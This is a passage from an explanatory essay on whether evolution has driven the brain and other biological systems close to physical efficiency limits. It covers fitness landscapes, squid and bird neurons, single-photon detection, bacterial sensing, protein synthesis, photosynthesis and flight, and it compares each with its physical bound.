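| Charging a membrane for each signal | Mixed | Partly. Wires need charge too, but less at low voltage or with smaller capacitance |
| Conduction at up to 100 metres a second | Biological material | No. Signals in wires travel at about half the speed of light |
| Energy in units of one ATP molecule | Biological material | No, though a transistor in a 2021 graphics chip used several hundred times as much per switch, from the figures in *Brain Efficiency* |
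| Minimum width of axons | Mixed | Not at this width. Small devices have their own faults, and Shankar and colleagues list variability as unsolved in neuromorphic hardware |
| Accuracy of voltage sensing | Physics, for sensors that measure charge next to a membrane in salty water | Not in this form. Electronic sensors have different thermal limits |
| Housekeeping | Upkeep of an organism | Mostly no, but chips leak current and memory needs refreshing |
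| Growth, repair and rewiring | Growth and upkeep of an organism | No for growth. A machine that learns throughout its life would need some equivalent of rewiring, which Shankar and colleagues count as an open problem |
| Fuel delivered by blood | Upkeep of an organism | No |
| Heat removal | Physics, made stricter by proteins that fail when hot | Yes, but a machine that used less energy could be smaller |

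## Can selection get stuck on a costlier design?

A brain might use more energy than it needs because of its materials and because of how evolution searches for designs. The nerve that controls a mammal's voice box is the usual example of evolution getting stuck on an inefficient design. On the left side, it runs from the brain down past the voice box, loops under the main artery near the heart and climbs back up the neck. In a giraffe, the detour is several metres long. The corresponding nerve in a fish takes a nearly direct route past the gills. As necks lengthened, each slight stretch of the nerve did little harm, whereas moving it to the other side of the artery would have required the embryo to develop differently. A far shorter nerve would work, but no small mutation produces one.

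This is a true local optimum, but a single nerve makes almost no difference to an animal's energy use. The question is whether selection has missed larger energy savings in the brain in the same way.

### Fitness landscapes

In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright pictured evolution as movement over a landscape. Each point is a genotype, an animal's complete set of gene variants. Its neighbours are the genotypes one mutation away, and its height is its fitness. Selection moves a population uphill, and the population stops when every neighbour is lower, even if a much higher peak exists elsewhere.

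Suppose an animal could save energy by changing two proteins that work together. Changing only one lowers fitness by 2% because the proteins no longer match, while changing both raises it by 5%. Selection removes animals with one change, so the population stays two mutations away from the better design.

A population can still cross a valley like this if the second mutation arises in an animal that already carries the first. Suppose each mutation occurs in one gene copy in a hundred million per generation. A mutation with a 2% disadvantage then persists at a frequency of about 10^-8 / 0.02, or one copy in two million. With an effective population size of 10,000, crossing takes about 50 billion generations on average, even if the two changes are always inherited together. With an effective population size of a billion, it takes about half a million generations. If the path needs one more harmful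 step, the wait is roughly two million times longer.

Large populations can therefore cross narrow fitness valleys, so microbes, which are enormously numerous, had a better chance than any animal of finding improvements that needed two changes at once. In practice, animals can evolve only along paths where each step is no worse than the last, or so slightly worse that it can spread by drift.

### Working with what already exists

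François Jacob's *Evolution and Tinkering* (1977) compares natural selection to a tinkerer, who uses whatever is lying around, rather than an engineer, who works to a plan with materials and tools made for the job. A good engineer comes close to the best that the technology of the day allows. Jacob's example of tinkering is the lung. Some fish in stagnant pools swallowed air and absorbed oxygen through the wall of the gullet. A larger surface absorbed more, so selection favoured pouches in the gullet, which gradually enlarged into lungs.

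The lung also shows that tinkering can produce a good design. *Comparison Between the Work of Synthetic Biologists and the Action of Evolution* points out that Darwin used the tinkering metaphor to describe how evolution proceeds, while Jacob tied it to the imperfection of the results. A process of tinkering doesn't have to produce imperfect results. Every stage between gullet and lung was useful to a fish, so selection could turn one into the other.

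Jacob's last example was the human brain, which he described as a new thinking cortex laid over an old emotional brain, like a jet engine on a horse cart. He took this from a theory of Paul MacLean's that most neuroscientists have since abandoned, because other vertebrates have counterparts of both parts and the two evolved together. His argument about biochemistry matters more for energy. He argued that because all living things share most of their chemistry, most biochemical invention must have happened very early, before there were animals. Later evolution mostly changed when, where and in what amounts cells make the same kinds of molecule. Vertebrates build their whole bodies from at most about 200 types of cell. On this account, it is unsurprising that nervous systems still signal with ions even though their size and layout have changed enormously.

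Development narrows the options further. A 1985 review by John Maynard Smith and eight colleagues defined a developmental constraint as a bias in, or a limit on, the variants that an organism's development produces. They distinguished universal constraints, such as the law of the lever, from local ones that hold only for particular groups of organisms. Nearly all mammals, including giraffes, have seven neck vertebrae, for instance. Embryos with a different number do occur, but the disturbance that changes the number usually damages other organs too. *Development and evolutionary constraints in animals*, by Galis, Metz and van Alphen, reviews hard constraints that can last over the timescale on which whole groups of animals evolve.

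Salazar-Ciudad (2021) objects in *Why call it developmental bias when it is just development?* that the term "constraint" misrepresents what development does. It suggests that development removes some variants from a full range, but there is no reason to expect such a range in the first place. This seems right, and it makes the feasible set easier to define. The set consists of what embryos can become, and forms outside it never arose for selection to reject.

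In *What is computational neuroscience?*, the neuroscientist Romain Brette argues that the brain can be optimal only relative to the path its lineage has taken, because evolution depends on history. A global optimiser, which finds the best of all the alternatives, would give the same answer wherever it started. Brette's example is mitochondria, which descend from bacteria that another cell captured. That event shaped all later animals, and it looks more like a lucky accident than the solution to an optimisation problem.

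Brette adds that fitness depends on the environment, including the other species in it, so the landscape keeps changing. This can free a population from a peak as well as trap it on one. A change that was harmful when food was plentiful may be useful in a famine, and by the time conditions return to normal, the population may be on the slope of another peak.

### Do landscapes with many dimensions have traps?

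A landscape drawn with two horizontal dimensions may make traps look more common than they are. An animal's genes can change in billions of ways, and a genotype is a peak only if all of them lower fitness. The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher made this objection to Wright in 1931. He guessed that with n directions of change, only about one in 2^n level points would be a true peak, which is about one in 10^30 for 100 directions.

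Fisher's guess assumes that each direction is as likely to lead up as down, whatever the other directions do. The answer is very different if every genotype has a random fitness, unrelated to that of its neighbours. A genotype with n neighbours is then a peak if it is the fittest of the n + 1, which has a probability of 1/(n + 1). With 20 genes that each come in two forms, there are about a million genotypes and roughly 50,000 peaks (2^20/21). With 30 genes there are about 35 million peaks. Adding genes makes any one genotype less likely to be a peak, but on this landscape it increases the total number of peaks. Real landscapes lie somewhere between these two cases, because genotypes that differ by one mutation usually have similar fitness.

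Wolfram Institute's *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?* uses a toy model to test whether selection gets stuck. Its organisms are patterns of coloured squares that grow row by row according to a rule, and a pattern's fitness is the number of rows it lasts before dying out. Patterns that never die count as failures. Each mutation changes one entry in the rule, and the program keeps it if the pattern lasts at least as long as before. With three colours, each rule has 52 possible mutations. In 100 runs with different random mutations, progress often stopped for long periods but always seemed to resume eventually. Mutations that didn't affect fitness were essential, because they accumulated until one more change improved it.

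This supports Fisher's side, but a smaller version of the model shows the limits of that support. One type of two-colour rule has only 524,288 symmetrical versions, so all of them can be checked. Together they produce 77 different patterns that die out. Evolution starting from the simplest rule could reach 75 of these, but every path to the other two passes through a rule that selection would reject. Even among those 75, a lineage that has gone down one branch often can't get to another.

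The rules of a toy model are not genes, so the proportion of missing patterns isn't evidence about animals, but the distinction the model illustrates still applies to them. Many dimensions make it likely that some improvement is available, but not that a particular better design is. More paths help only if one leads to that design through intermediates that all work. For example, an axon with a single layer of extra insulation already conducts slightly better than a bare one. But a speck of copper in an axon does nothing for the animal until its cells can also purify the metal, join the specks into a wire and connect the wire to something, so brains could keep improving for ever without getting any closer to copper wiring.

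### Giant axons and sheathed ones

If lineages get stuck, some animals should use more energy than others to solve the same problem. Comparisons between such animals are hard to interpret, because the design that uses more energy may also do something better.

A squid escapes by squirting water, and the command travels along giant axons up to about half a millimetre wide. At 20 degrees Celsius they conduct at about 25 metres a second. A frog's axon wrapped in fatty myelin reaches the same speed at a width of only 12 micrometres. The squid's axon has about 1,700 times the cross-sectional area, and the textbook *Basic Neurochemistry* puts its energy use at about 5,000 times the frog's. A rough calculation gives a ratio of the same order. The squid's axon has a capacitance of about 16,000 picofarads per millimetre and the frog's has about 2, so each spike in the squid's axon has to move thousands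 of times as much charge.

Squids may well be stuck with a less efficient design, but some shrimps, copepods and earthworms evolved sheaths of their own, so the first steps towards one are possible from several starting points. Brette suggests why squids might have gained little from evolving one. The physiologist Alan Hodgkin estimated that a giant axon fires no more than a few times a minute. Its spikes let in only about 1/300 as much sodium as leaks in anyway, so even spikes that let in no sodium would barely reduce the work of pumping. A sheath would save energy on each spike, but other cells would use energy to make it and to maintain it all the time.

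That explanation is incomplete, because the leak comes through the giant axon's large membrane. A frog's axon has about a fortieth as much membrane per millimetre, and a sheath covers most of it. A squid with such axons would have fewer leaked ions to pump back, but whether it used less energy overall would depend on how much energy the sheath needed.

The channels in the giant axon seem well suited to its job. Adding sodium channels brings in current faster but also raises the membrane's effective capacitance, which slows the spike. In 1975 Hodgkin calculated the density that would give the highest speed, and the real density was of the same order of magnitude. The calculation worked less well for other axons. Brette interprets this as a sign that speed matters most in an escape reflex, whereas energy matters more in axons that fire often. So the squid's channels reflect a different trade-off,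 while its lack of a sheath remains a good candidate for a worse optimum. Vertebrates have the sheath, so the human brain isn't stuck with that design.

### Cheaper neurons in birds

Birds have more neurons than mammals of similar size, but a pigeon neuron seems to use only about a third as much glucose as a typical mammalian one. Von Eugen, Endepols and colleagues (2022) calculated this in *Avian neurons consume three times less glucose than mammalian neurons* by dividing the estimated glucose consumption of pigeon brains by their number of neurons.

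*Bird neurons use three times less glucose than mammalian neurons* (von Eugen, 2022) reports that the difference in glucose use is too large to be explained by bird neurons' small size alone. Data from mammals support this. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) found that glucose use per neuron varied by only 40% across six species of rodents and primates, including humans, and did not depend on how densely the neurons were packed. Densely packed neurons are generally smaller, so within mammals smaller neurons don't seem to use much less energy.

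The researchers don't yet know the mechanism, but they suggest that small size, a high body temperature and the layout of the bird brain may act together, according to Technology Networks' *Bird Neurons Use Three Times Less Glucose Than Mammalian Neurons*. Temperature could plausibly contribute because ion channels open and close faster when warm, which can reduce the wasteful overlap between sodium and potassium currents. If so, the animal as a whole may save less energy than its neurons do, since a warmer body needs more fuel.

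If a mammal could have pigeon-like neurons with no loss of performance, though, a human would save about two-thirds of the brain's resting energy use, or 13% of the body's total. By the proportional rule used earlier for fitness, that advantage is more than 2,000 times the threshold below which drift outweighs selection. If small steps led from mammalian neurons to this design, selection would almost certainly have produced it. So either mammals can't reach it by small steps, or their neurons do something extra with the energy.

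Von Eugen and colleagues lean towards the view that birds' neurons are more efficient. They raise the possibility that mammals' apparently fixed energy use per neuron has limited how large their brains could grow, as we would expect if selection were stuck on a design that uses more energy. The measurements can't show which neurons are more efficient, because they give glucose use per neuron, not per bit or per decision. If a pigeon's neuron handled a third as much information as a mammal's, it would be no more efficient. Birds' behaviour makes such a large difference less likely, but the cleverest birds are crows and parrots, and the measurements come from pigeons.

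This is still the best evidence that one group of vertebrates may be stuck with neurons that use more energy than another's. To confirm it, researchers would have to measure information and energy use in matching bird and mammal neurons, as they have done for the photoreceptors of different flies. Even if confirmed, a threefold waste of energy would explain very little of a gap of 100,000 times or more.

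### Sharks, bony fish and leaking vesicles

Sharks and rays have large brains for fish. In 2000 Göran Nilsson and colleagues measured sodium–potassium pump activity in brain tissue from four species of sharks and rays and eleven species of bony fish. The sharks' and rays' brains were about three times as heavy on average but had about a third as much pump activity per gram, so total pump activity per brain was about the same in both groups.

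A gram of shark brain may use less energy than a gram of bony fish brain because it does less, with fewer neurons or neurons that fire less often. The equal totals fit a simple trade-off in which sharks have more brain tissue but each gram is less active. Nilsson's team also measured how much pumping the tissue could do in a test tube, which is only a guide to energy use in a living fish. Without a measure of what each brain accomplishes, the comparison can't show that bony fish waste two-thirds of their energy, or that either group is on a lower peak.

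The proton leak that Pulido and Ryan found in synaptic vesicles is a different case, because nobody has found an animal without it. Their highest estimate is that the leak uses 44% of a resting nerve terminal's energy. At that rate, it would use about 0.09 watts across a human brain, or 0.4% of the brain's power. Stopping it would give a selective advantage of roughly 0.0009, which is about 18 times the drift threshold in humans. Selection could act on it even more easily in animals with larger populations.

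The leak is therefore large enough that selection should have removed it if a simple, harmless mutation could. It may be a side effect of loading vesicles quickly. A nerve terminal needs full vesicles ready for the next spike, and the protein that loads them, through which the protons escape, may be unable to work quickly and also shut tightly afterwards. The leak could also be a local optimum, if a tighter protein would need several mutations that are harmful individually. Biochemists could try to distinguish these explanations by making many variants of the protein and looking for one that loads as fast and leaks less. If such a variant differed by a single mutation and had no drawbacks, the leak would be hard to reconcile with the view that selection has perfected the synapse. If it differed by several mutations with harmful intermediates, the leak would be a local optimum.

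### What does convergence show?

Defenders of the brain's efficiency point instead to separate lineages that arrived at the same solution. If history decided the outcome, these lineages should have arrived at different ones. In one of Cannell's examples, large brains and long lives evolved separately in primates, whales and elephants. His *Brain Efficiency* puts the number of neurons in the neocortex at about 20 billion in humans, 37 billion in the long-finned pilot whale and 6 billion in elephants.

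The brains are less alike than this suggests. An elephant's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human's, but 97% of them are in the cerebellum, according to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, which links this to the problem of coordinating such a large body. A research abstract quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Neurons And Intelligence* describes the cortex of whales and elephants as thin, with sparse neurons and slow axons. The three lineages may still occupy different points on one Pareto frontier, but the argument would then lose part of its evidence, which was that they had reached the same point.

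What the three do share has a simpler explanation. Their last common ancestor, a small mammal that lived roughly 100 million years ago, already had a layered cortex, the same types of neuron, myelin, and the same channels and pumps. We can weigh any shared feature as evidence by comparing how likely it would be if the feature were optimal with how likely it would be if it were not:

strength of evidence = P(shared feature | optimal) / P(shared feature | not optimal)

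Large size and long life weren't in the common ancestor, so finding them together in three lineages suggests that they suit each other, and the likelihood ratio for those features is above 1. But all three lineages inherited sodium channels and couldn't have replaced them through small changes, so they would use them whether or not the channels were near a physical limit. The probability of finding the channels in all three is close to 1 in either case. The ratio is therefore also close to 1, and the shared channels aren't evidence of how near they are to the limit.

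Older splits make a better test. *American Crow Brain Activity in Response to Conspecific Vocalizations* notes that birds and mammals diverged about 300 million years ago and reached advanced cognition with brains of different structure. Octopuses, whose ancestors separated from ours more than 500 million years ago, reached it with yet another layout. The repeated evolution of clever animals is good evidence that networks of neurons are an effective way to control behaviour, and that selection can produce them from several starting points. It suggests that selection reached a good optimum within the limits of what animals inherited.

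Comparing animals can't tell us about designs outside their shared inheritance. Some biologists think that comb jellies, which are soft-bodied sea animals, evolved neurons independently of all other animals. But those neurons would still have been made from membranes, ATP and ion channels, because the single-celled ancestors of animals already had all three.

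## Has evolution reached physical limits in other organs and molecules?

Physicists have calculated the best performance that any design could achieve for some organs and molecules other than the brain. In the comment that Noosphere89 quoted, Cannell said that cells are near the Landauer bound and that eyes operate "at optical and quantum limits, down to single photon detection". If evolution usually reaches such limits, we have some reason to expect the same of the brain. How strong that reason is depends on how good evolution's record is and how the cases were chosen.

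### Detecting single photons

No eye can respond to less than one photon, the smallest unit of light. Rods, the cells that vertebrates use in dim light, reach this limit. *Controllable stimulation of retinal rod cells using single photons* (2013) describes sending flashes of exactly one photon to rods from the toad *Xenopus laevis* and recording the cells' responses. Earlier experimenters had used faint flashes in which the number of photons varied, so they had to infer the response to one photon statistically. *Quantum imaging with sub-Poissonian light* (2019) reports that in an experiment with single photons a toad rod responded to 29% of them. A perfect detector would respond to all of them, or about 3.4 times as many.

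Rods also give few false signals. Heat alone triggers a rod about once every five minutes, according to *Direct measurement of darkness using a standard single-photon avalanche photodiode* (2024), while standard single-photon detectors give 10 to 1,000 false counts a second. But rods are tiny, and the patch of human retina that a typical experiment illuminates contains about 14,000 of them. Together they produce about 50 false signals a second, which is no better than many detectors.

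The whole eye detects light less efficiently than a single rod. *Retinal and post-retinal contributions to the quantum efficiency of the human eye* (2012) estimates the eye's efficiency at 10–30% from the light lost inside it, but at only 3–6% from what people report seeing. In *Direct detection of a single photon by humans*, Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues (2016) asked three young men which of two moments had contained a photon. They were right for 51.6% of 2,420 photons, barely distinguishable from guessing, and for 60% when they felt confident. Only about 6% of the photons can have produced a signal in the retina, partly because the apparatus lost some. If the men had noticed every such signal and guessed the rest of the time, they would have scored 53%. The result is therefore consistent with the brain using much of what the rods detect, but it is too imprecise to establish this. *Processing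 of single-photon responses in the mammalian On and Off retinal pathways* describes one pathway in the retina that removes nearly all single-photon responses, and gives estimates of the human threshold ranging from a few activated molecules to several tens.

Sensitivity is also different from energy efficiency. Fly photoreceptors respond to single photons too, but in bright light, blowfly photoreceptors use about 2 × 10^8 times as much energy per transmitted bit as the Landauer bound.

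### The facets of an insect's eye

A compound eye consists of many small lenses, called facets, that point in slightly different directions. Light spreads out as it passes through a narrow opening. This effect, diffraction, blurs the view through a facet of width D over an angle of about λ/D radians, where λ is the wavelength. Wider facets blur less, but fewer of them fit on the eye. If the eye is a ball of radius R, neighbouring facets point D/R radians apart. The eye captures the most detail when the two angles are about equal:

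λ/D = D/R, so D = √(λR)

For an eye with a radius of 1 millimetre and light with a wavelength of 0.5 micrometres, the best facet width is about 22 micrometres, close to a honeybee's. In 1952 Horace Barlow found that facet width in bees, wasps and their relatives rises with the square root of eye size, as the formula predicts.

The bee's eye is nearly as sharp as a compound eye of its size can be, but that limit applies only to compound eyes. A single lens as wide as the whole eye, 2 millimetres, would blur light over an angle about 90 times smaller than each of the bee's small lenses does. Human vision in daylight comes close to the diffraction limit for a lens of that width. A compound eye would need a radius of about 8 metres to see as sharply. Compound eyes are a poor design for sharpness, though they have other advantages, such as a very wide view.

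### Bacterial sensing

For almost fifty years, biophysicists thought that bacteria also worked close to a physical limit. *E. coli* finds food by swimming in straight runs, broken by tumbles that turn it in a random direction. It compares the concentration of a chemical now with the concentration a moment ago, and tumbles less often when conditions are improving. Because molecules reach the cell at random times, even a perfect counter would make errors. Howard Berg and Edward Purcell calculated the minimum error in 1977 and concluded that bacteria come close to it. Bialek and Setayeshgar later argued in *Physical limits to biochemical signaling* that experiments on signalling inside cells are also consistent with performance near such a limit.

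Berg and Purcell had shown that accurate sensing was possible, and Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024) tested whether bacteria achieve it in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*. They calculated how much information the arriving molecules carry about whether the concentration is rising or falling. They then tracked swimming cells and measured how an enzyme that controls tumbling responded to small changes in the level of aspartate, a chemical that attracts the bacteria. In shallow gradients, the enzyme's activity carried at most about 1.4% of the available information. The share rose to about 10% in steeper gradients, where even a poor sensor can tell which way the concentration is changing. Kamino (2026), in *E. coli chemosensing accuracy is not limited by stochastic molecule arrivals*, also reports a hundredfold gap between the information available and the information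 the cells capture.

Another bacterium, *Vibrio ordalii*, had seemed to be within a factor of six of the limit. Mattingly and colleagues point out that this estimate was based on the cell averaging its measurements over only 0.1 seconds, when it could average them over about 0.45 seconds. The achievable precision rises with the cube of the averaging time, so the gap should be about 90 times larger.

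In *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (2026), Endres finds the work compelling but notes that an ideal cell would climb a gradient only a few times faster than a real one. He also wants detailed simulations of the cell's chemistry to check the result. In *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* (2026), he calls the low figure "unexpected and difficult to interpret".

Genetic drift is an unlikely explanation, because *E. coli* populations are so large that selection can act on tiny advantages. Extra information may bring too little benefit to justify the energy it takes. Or the sensor's jobs may conflict, since it has to respond to many chemicals over a huge range of concentrations. Mattingly and colleagues suggest looking for individual cells or mutants that do better. Finding any would show that a better sensor is possible for the bacterium.

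### Building proteins and turning rotors

Protein synthesis is the best support for Cannell's claim about cells. A ribosome joins amino acids in the order that a strand of RNA specifies. In *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells*, Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues (2017) compared the energy this takes with the minimum that any physical process would need to turn a random mixture of amino acids into a particular sequence. With 20 equally common types, the minimum is kT ln 20, or 1.24 × 10^-20 joules per amino acid. The cell uses four molecules of ATP per amino acid, which supply 3.17 × 10^-19 joules, or 26 times the minimum, though the paper's abstract describes the gap as about an order of magnitude. Copying DNA takes 12 molecules of ATP per letter, or 165 times the minimum for that process.

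Choosing one of 20 amino acids takes about 4.3 bits, so the ribosome uses about 0.46 electronvolts per bit. Cannell gives 0.1 to 1 electronvolts as the practical minimum for a useful bit, so by his standard the ribosome is at the limit.

The figure of 26 covers only the joining of amino acids. Cells also have to replace damaged proteins, and when Kempes and colleagues include this, the smallest bacteria use over ten times as much energy per useful amino acid as the largest. If we treat every amino acid as distinguishable from every other, the minimum energy rises by a factor of 1.6 and the gap falls from 26 to 16.

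The small gap also does not show that selection produced it. Kempes and colleagues accept that most chemical processes that could do the same job might be about as efficient. This may be because one ATP molecule supplies about 19 kT, so any reaction that uses a few of them to select one of 20 options will use at most a few tens of times the minimum energy.

ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes most of an animal's ATP, does better. Protons flow through it and turn a rotor, which forces the ingredients of ATP together. Part of the enzyme can run in reverse, using ATP to turn the rotor. In 1998 Ryohei Yasuda and colleagues attached a long filament to the rotor as a load and found that nearly all the energy of each ATP molecule went into turning the filament. The second law of thermodynamics allows no more than 100%, so no evolved machine is known to come closer to a physical limit.

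Muscle is less efficient. Myosin, the protein that pulls muscle fibres together, turns at best about 40% of ATP's energy into work, according to Yanagida, Fujita and Iwaki (2025), in *The Demon Hidden Behind Life's Ultra-Energy-Efficient Information Processing*. They propose that myosin captures the energy of random kicks of about 8 kT, which occur about once in 3,000 tries. But they chose 8 kT because it is 40% of the 20 kT in an ATP molecule, so the model can't explain the 40%. Their suggestion that living things process information efficiently in the same way is speculative.

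Neurons depend on molecular machines such as the sodium–potassium pump, which already puts about 70% of ATP's energy into moving ions. Even a perfect pump would therefore reduce the energy for each signal by less than a third.

### Photosynthesis

Byrnes and Cannell disagreed about photosynthesis partly because they compared different stages of it. *Comparing Photosynthetic and Photovoltaic Efficiencies and Recognizing the Potential for Improvement* (Blankenship, Tiede, Barber et al., 2011) reports that, under good conditions, nearly every photon a plant absorbs leads to a stable chemical product. Yet crops typically store no more than 1% of a year's sunlight as harvestable energy. Because solar panels don't store energy as plants do, Blankenship and colleagues compared crops with panels that power equipment for splitting water into hydrogen and oxygen. With the panels of 2011, such a system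 would store 10–11%, and panels have improved since.

Plants use only visible light, which carries about half the sun's energy. They also capture light in two stages that compete for the same colours, which nearly halves the efficiency they could have if each stage used different ones. A plant with this layout could store at most about 12% of the energy in sunlight. Known losses reduce this maximum to 4.6% for most plants and 6% for plants such as maize. During rapid growth, the two groups reach 3.5% and 4.3%. The second law of thermodynamics would allow a solar converter to reach about 66%. A fast-growing plant can therefore reach three-quarters of the limit for its own design, but about 5% of the physical limit.

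Blankenship and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to "legacy biochemistry" that plants inherited from organisms that didn't use light. They add that selection favours reproduction in competition with neighbours rather than maximum growth, and that solar panels can't build copies of themselves.

Rubisco, the enzyme that captures carbon dioxide in nearly all photosynthesis, is slow and sometimes captures oxygen instead, which wastes energy. Researchers tested about 500 varieties and found that *Rubisco is slow across the tree of life*. In 2010 Yonatan Savir and colleagues argued that the enzyme is nearly as good as its chemistry allows. They proposed that a faster Rubisco is worse at telling the two gases apart, and that each species has close to the best compromise for its surroundings.

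Later work suggests that the trade-off is weaker. *Rubisco Adaptation Is More Limited by Phylogenetic Constraint Than by Catalytic Trade-off* reports that, even in the strongest trade-off it detected, one property explained only 21–37% of the variation in another. Cummins, Kannappan and Gready (2018), in *Directions for Optimization of Photosynthetic Carbon Fixation*, also questioned whether chemistry constrains the enzyme so tightly. Commenting on their paper, Tcherkez and colleagues (2018) cautioned that chemists don't fully understand how the reaction works. Cummins and colleagues replied in their *Response*, based on about 150 Rubiscos, that the enzymes vary far more than expected.

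Rubisco's evolutionary history partly explains why it reacts with oxygen as well as carbon dioxide. *Biochemical characterization of predicted Precambrian RuBisCO* argues that the air of the Proterozoic, the eon that ended about 540 million years ago, gave no advantage to an enzyme that could tell the two gases apart. Maize and similar plants have since evolved to capture carbon first with a different enzyme, which doesn't react with oxygen, and then concentrate carbon dioxide near Rubisco. Their Rubiscos are generally faster and less selective, according to *Photorespiratory Engineering from an Evolutionary Perspective*. So even if Rubisco is the best enzyme of its kind, physics doesn't require an enzyme that captures carbon to react with oxygen too.

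### Flight

AI Impacts (2020), a research organisation, compared animals and aircraft by mass times distance per unit of energy. A wandering albatross ranked first with about 2.2 kilogram-metres per joule, while a Boeing 747 scored about 0.6. In 2022 AI Impacts added the Zephyr S, a light solar-powered drone, which scored 112, about 50 times the albatross's score.

Ignoring weight, the monarch butterfly flies about 200 times as far per unit of energy as the Zephyr, but it weighs roughly half a gram and the drone about 75 kilograms. Before it included the Zephyr, AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* estimated that the best animal flew 3,000 to 20,000 times as far per unit of energy as the best machine.

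The Zephyr's score can't be the energy its flight really took. In steady, level flight,

mass × distance / energy = (lift / drag) × efficiency / g

where g is 9.8 metres per second squared. A score of 112 would require lift about 1,100 times as large as drag even with a perfect motor, and the best gliders reach about 70. AI Impacts left out the energy that flyers collect on the way, which for the Zephyr means sunlight. The albatross benefits from the same omission because it soars on the wind.

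AI Impacts regards the comparison as weak evidence, since it covers few cases and neither evolution nor engineers optimized only for these measures. The comparison is even weaker evidence about physical limits, because flight has no single minimum energy. Longer wings, for example, can reduce the energy needed to cover the same distance.

### The backward-facing retina

In a vertebrate's eye, light passes through layers of nerve cells before it reaches the photoreceptors. The nerve fibres also lie in front of the photoreceptors and leave through a hole in the retina, which causes a blind spot. An octopus has its photoreceptors in front and no blind spot. Cannell considers the vertebrate arrangement, if anything, the better one, although it is a popular example of bad design.

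In 2009 Ronald Kröger and Oliver Biehlmaier calculated that vertebrate eyes save space by having the retina's nerve cells in front of the photoreceptors, where they fit inside the eyeball. These cells also compress the image, so a thin nerve can carry it to the brain. An octopus does little processing in its retina and needs thick bundles of fibres behind the eye. The extra tissue in front of a vertebrate's photoreceptors does little harm to sharpness, and birds of prey, which also have it, have the sharpest vision of any animal.

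The case against the vertebrate retina is stronger for large eyes. The retina's area grows with the square of the eye's width, while the eye's volume grows with the cube, so a large eye has spare room inside. Kröger and Biehlmaier accepted that the octopus's arrangement may be better in large-eyed species. An engineer could also put the compressing cells behind the photoreceptors and gain both advantages, but small mutations would be unlikely to produce that change.

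Steiner thought a forward-facing retina would probably suit humans better, but put the difference at well under a factor of ten. Neither view shows how close an eye is to a physical limit, because both compare one evolved retina with another or with a modest rearrangement of it.

### What separates the successes from the shortfalls?

The table lists the cases for which we can state a limit that doesn't assume the animal's or plant's own design.

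| Case | Performance | Limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary motor of ATP synthase | Nearly 100% of ATP's energy becomes work | 100% | Close to 1 |
| Toad rod | Responds to 29% of photons | 100% | 3.4 times |
| Building a protein | 3.2 × 10^-19 joules per amino acid | 1.2 × 10^-20 joules | 26 times |
| Crop over a year | Stores about 1% of sunlight | About 66% | 66 times |
| Sharpness of a 2-millimetre compound eye | Blur of 0.022 radians | 0.00025 radians for one lens of that width | 90 times |
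| *E. coli* sensing in a shallow gradient | Uses about 1% of the information | 100% | 100 times |
| Copying DNA | 9.5 × 10^-19 joules per letter | 5.7 × 10^-21 joules | 165 times |

Perhaps evolution nears a physical limit when a single molecular or sensory event has a well-defined limit and directly affects fitness, and falls short when chemistry that evolved early fixed the design. This fits rod cells, which come close to their limit, and crops, which don't. It also fits the different stages of photosynthesis, since plants use almost every photon they absorb but lose most of the energy through the chemistry they inherited.

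This explanation fits the other cases less well. Physics sets a sharp limit on how accurately *E. coli* can sense its surroundings, and sensing helps the cell find food, yet it uses about 1% of the available information. ATP synthase and the ribosome are among the oldest molecular machines, and no lineage has replaced them, so a design fixed early can still be efficient.

The number of steps may matter as much. If six successive steps each keep half the energy, only 1.6% remains at the end. Catching a photon and turning a rotor are close to single steps, whereas *E. coli* loses most of its information in the signalling after molecules arrive. But both explanations come from the cases they are meant to explain, and seven cases are too few to test either.

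By both explanations, computing in the brain should fall short of its physical limit, because it takes many steps and depends on ion channels and pumps that animals inherited from single-celled ancestors. Some of its parts, including the pump and the voltage sensors, do work near their limits, but crops also fall short overall despite having nearly perfect parts. Kempes and colleagues cite estimates that put synapses 10^5 to 10^8 times above the Landauer bound, a far larger gap than any in the table.

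The record would be weak evidence even if it contained only successes, because nobody chose the cases at random. If just one trait in a hundred came close to a physical limit, an organism with a thousand traits would still provide ten successes, enough for an impressive list. A writer could produce the same list if half of all traits came close, so the list barely helps us decide which is true. A fairer test would choose the traits and the measures before anyone knew the results. Bacterial sensing shows the risk of skipping such a test, since it was considered a success for decades before anyone measured how much information the cells used.
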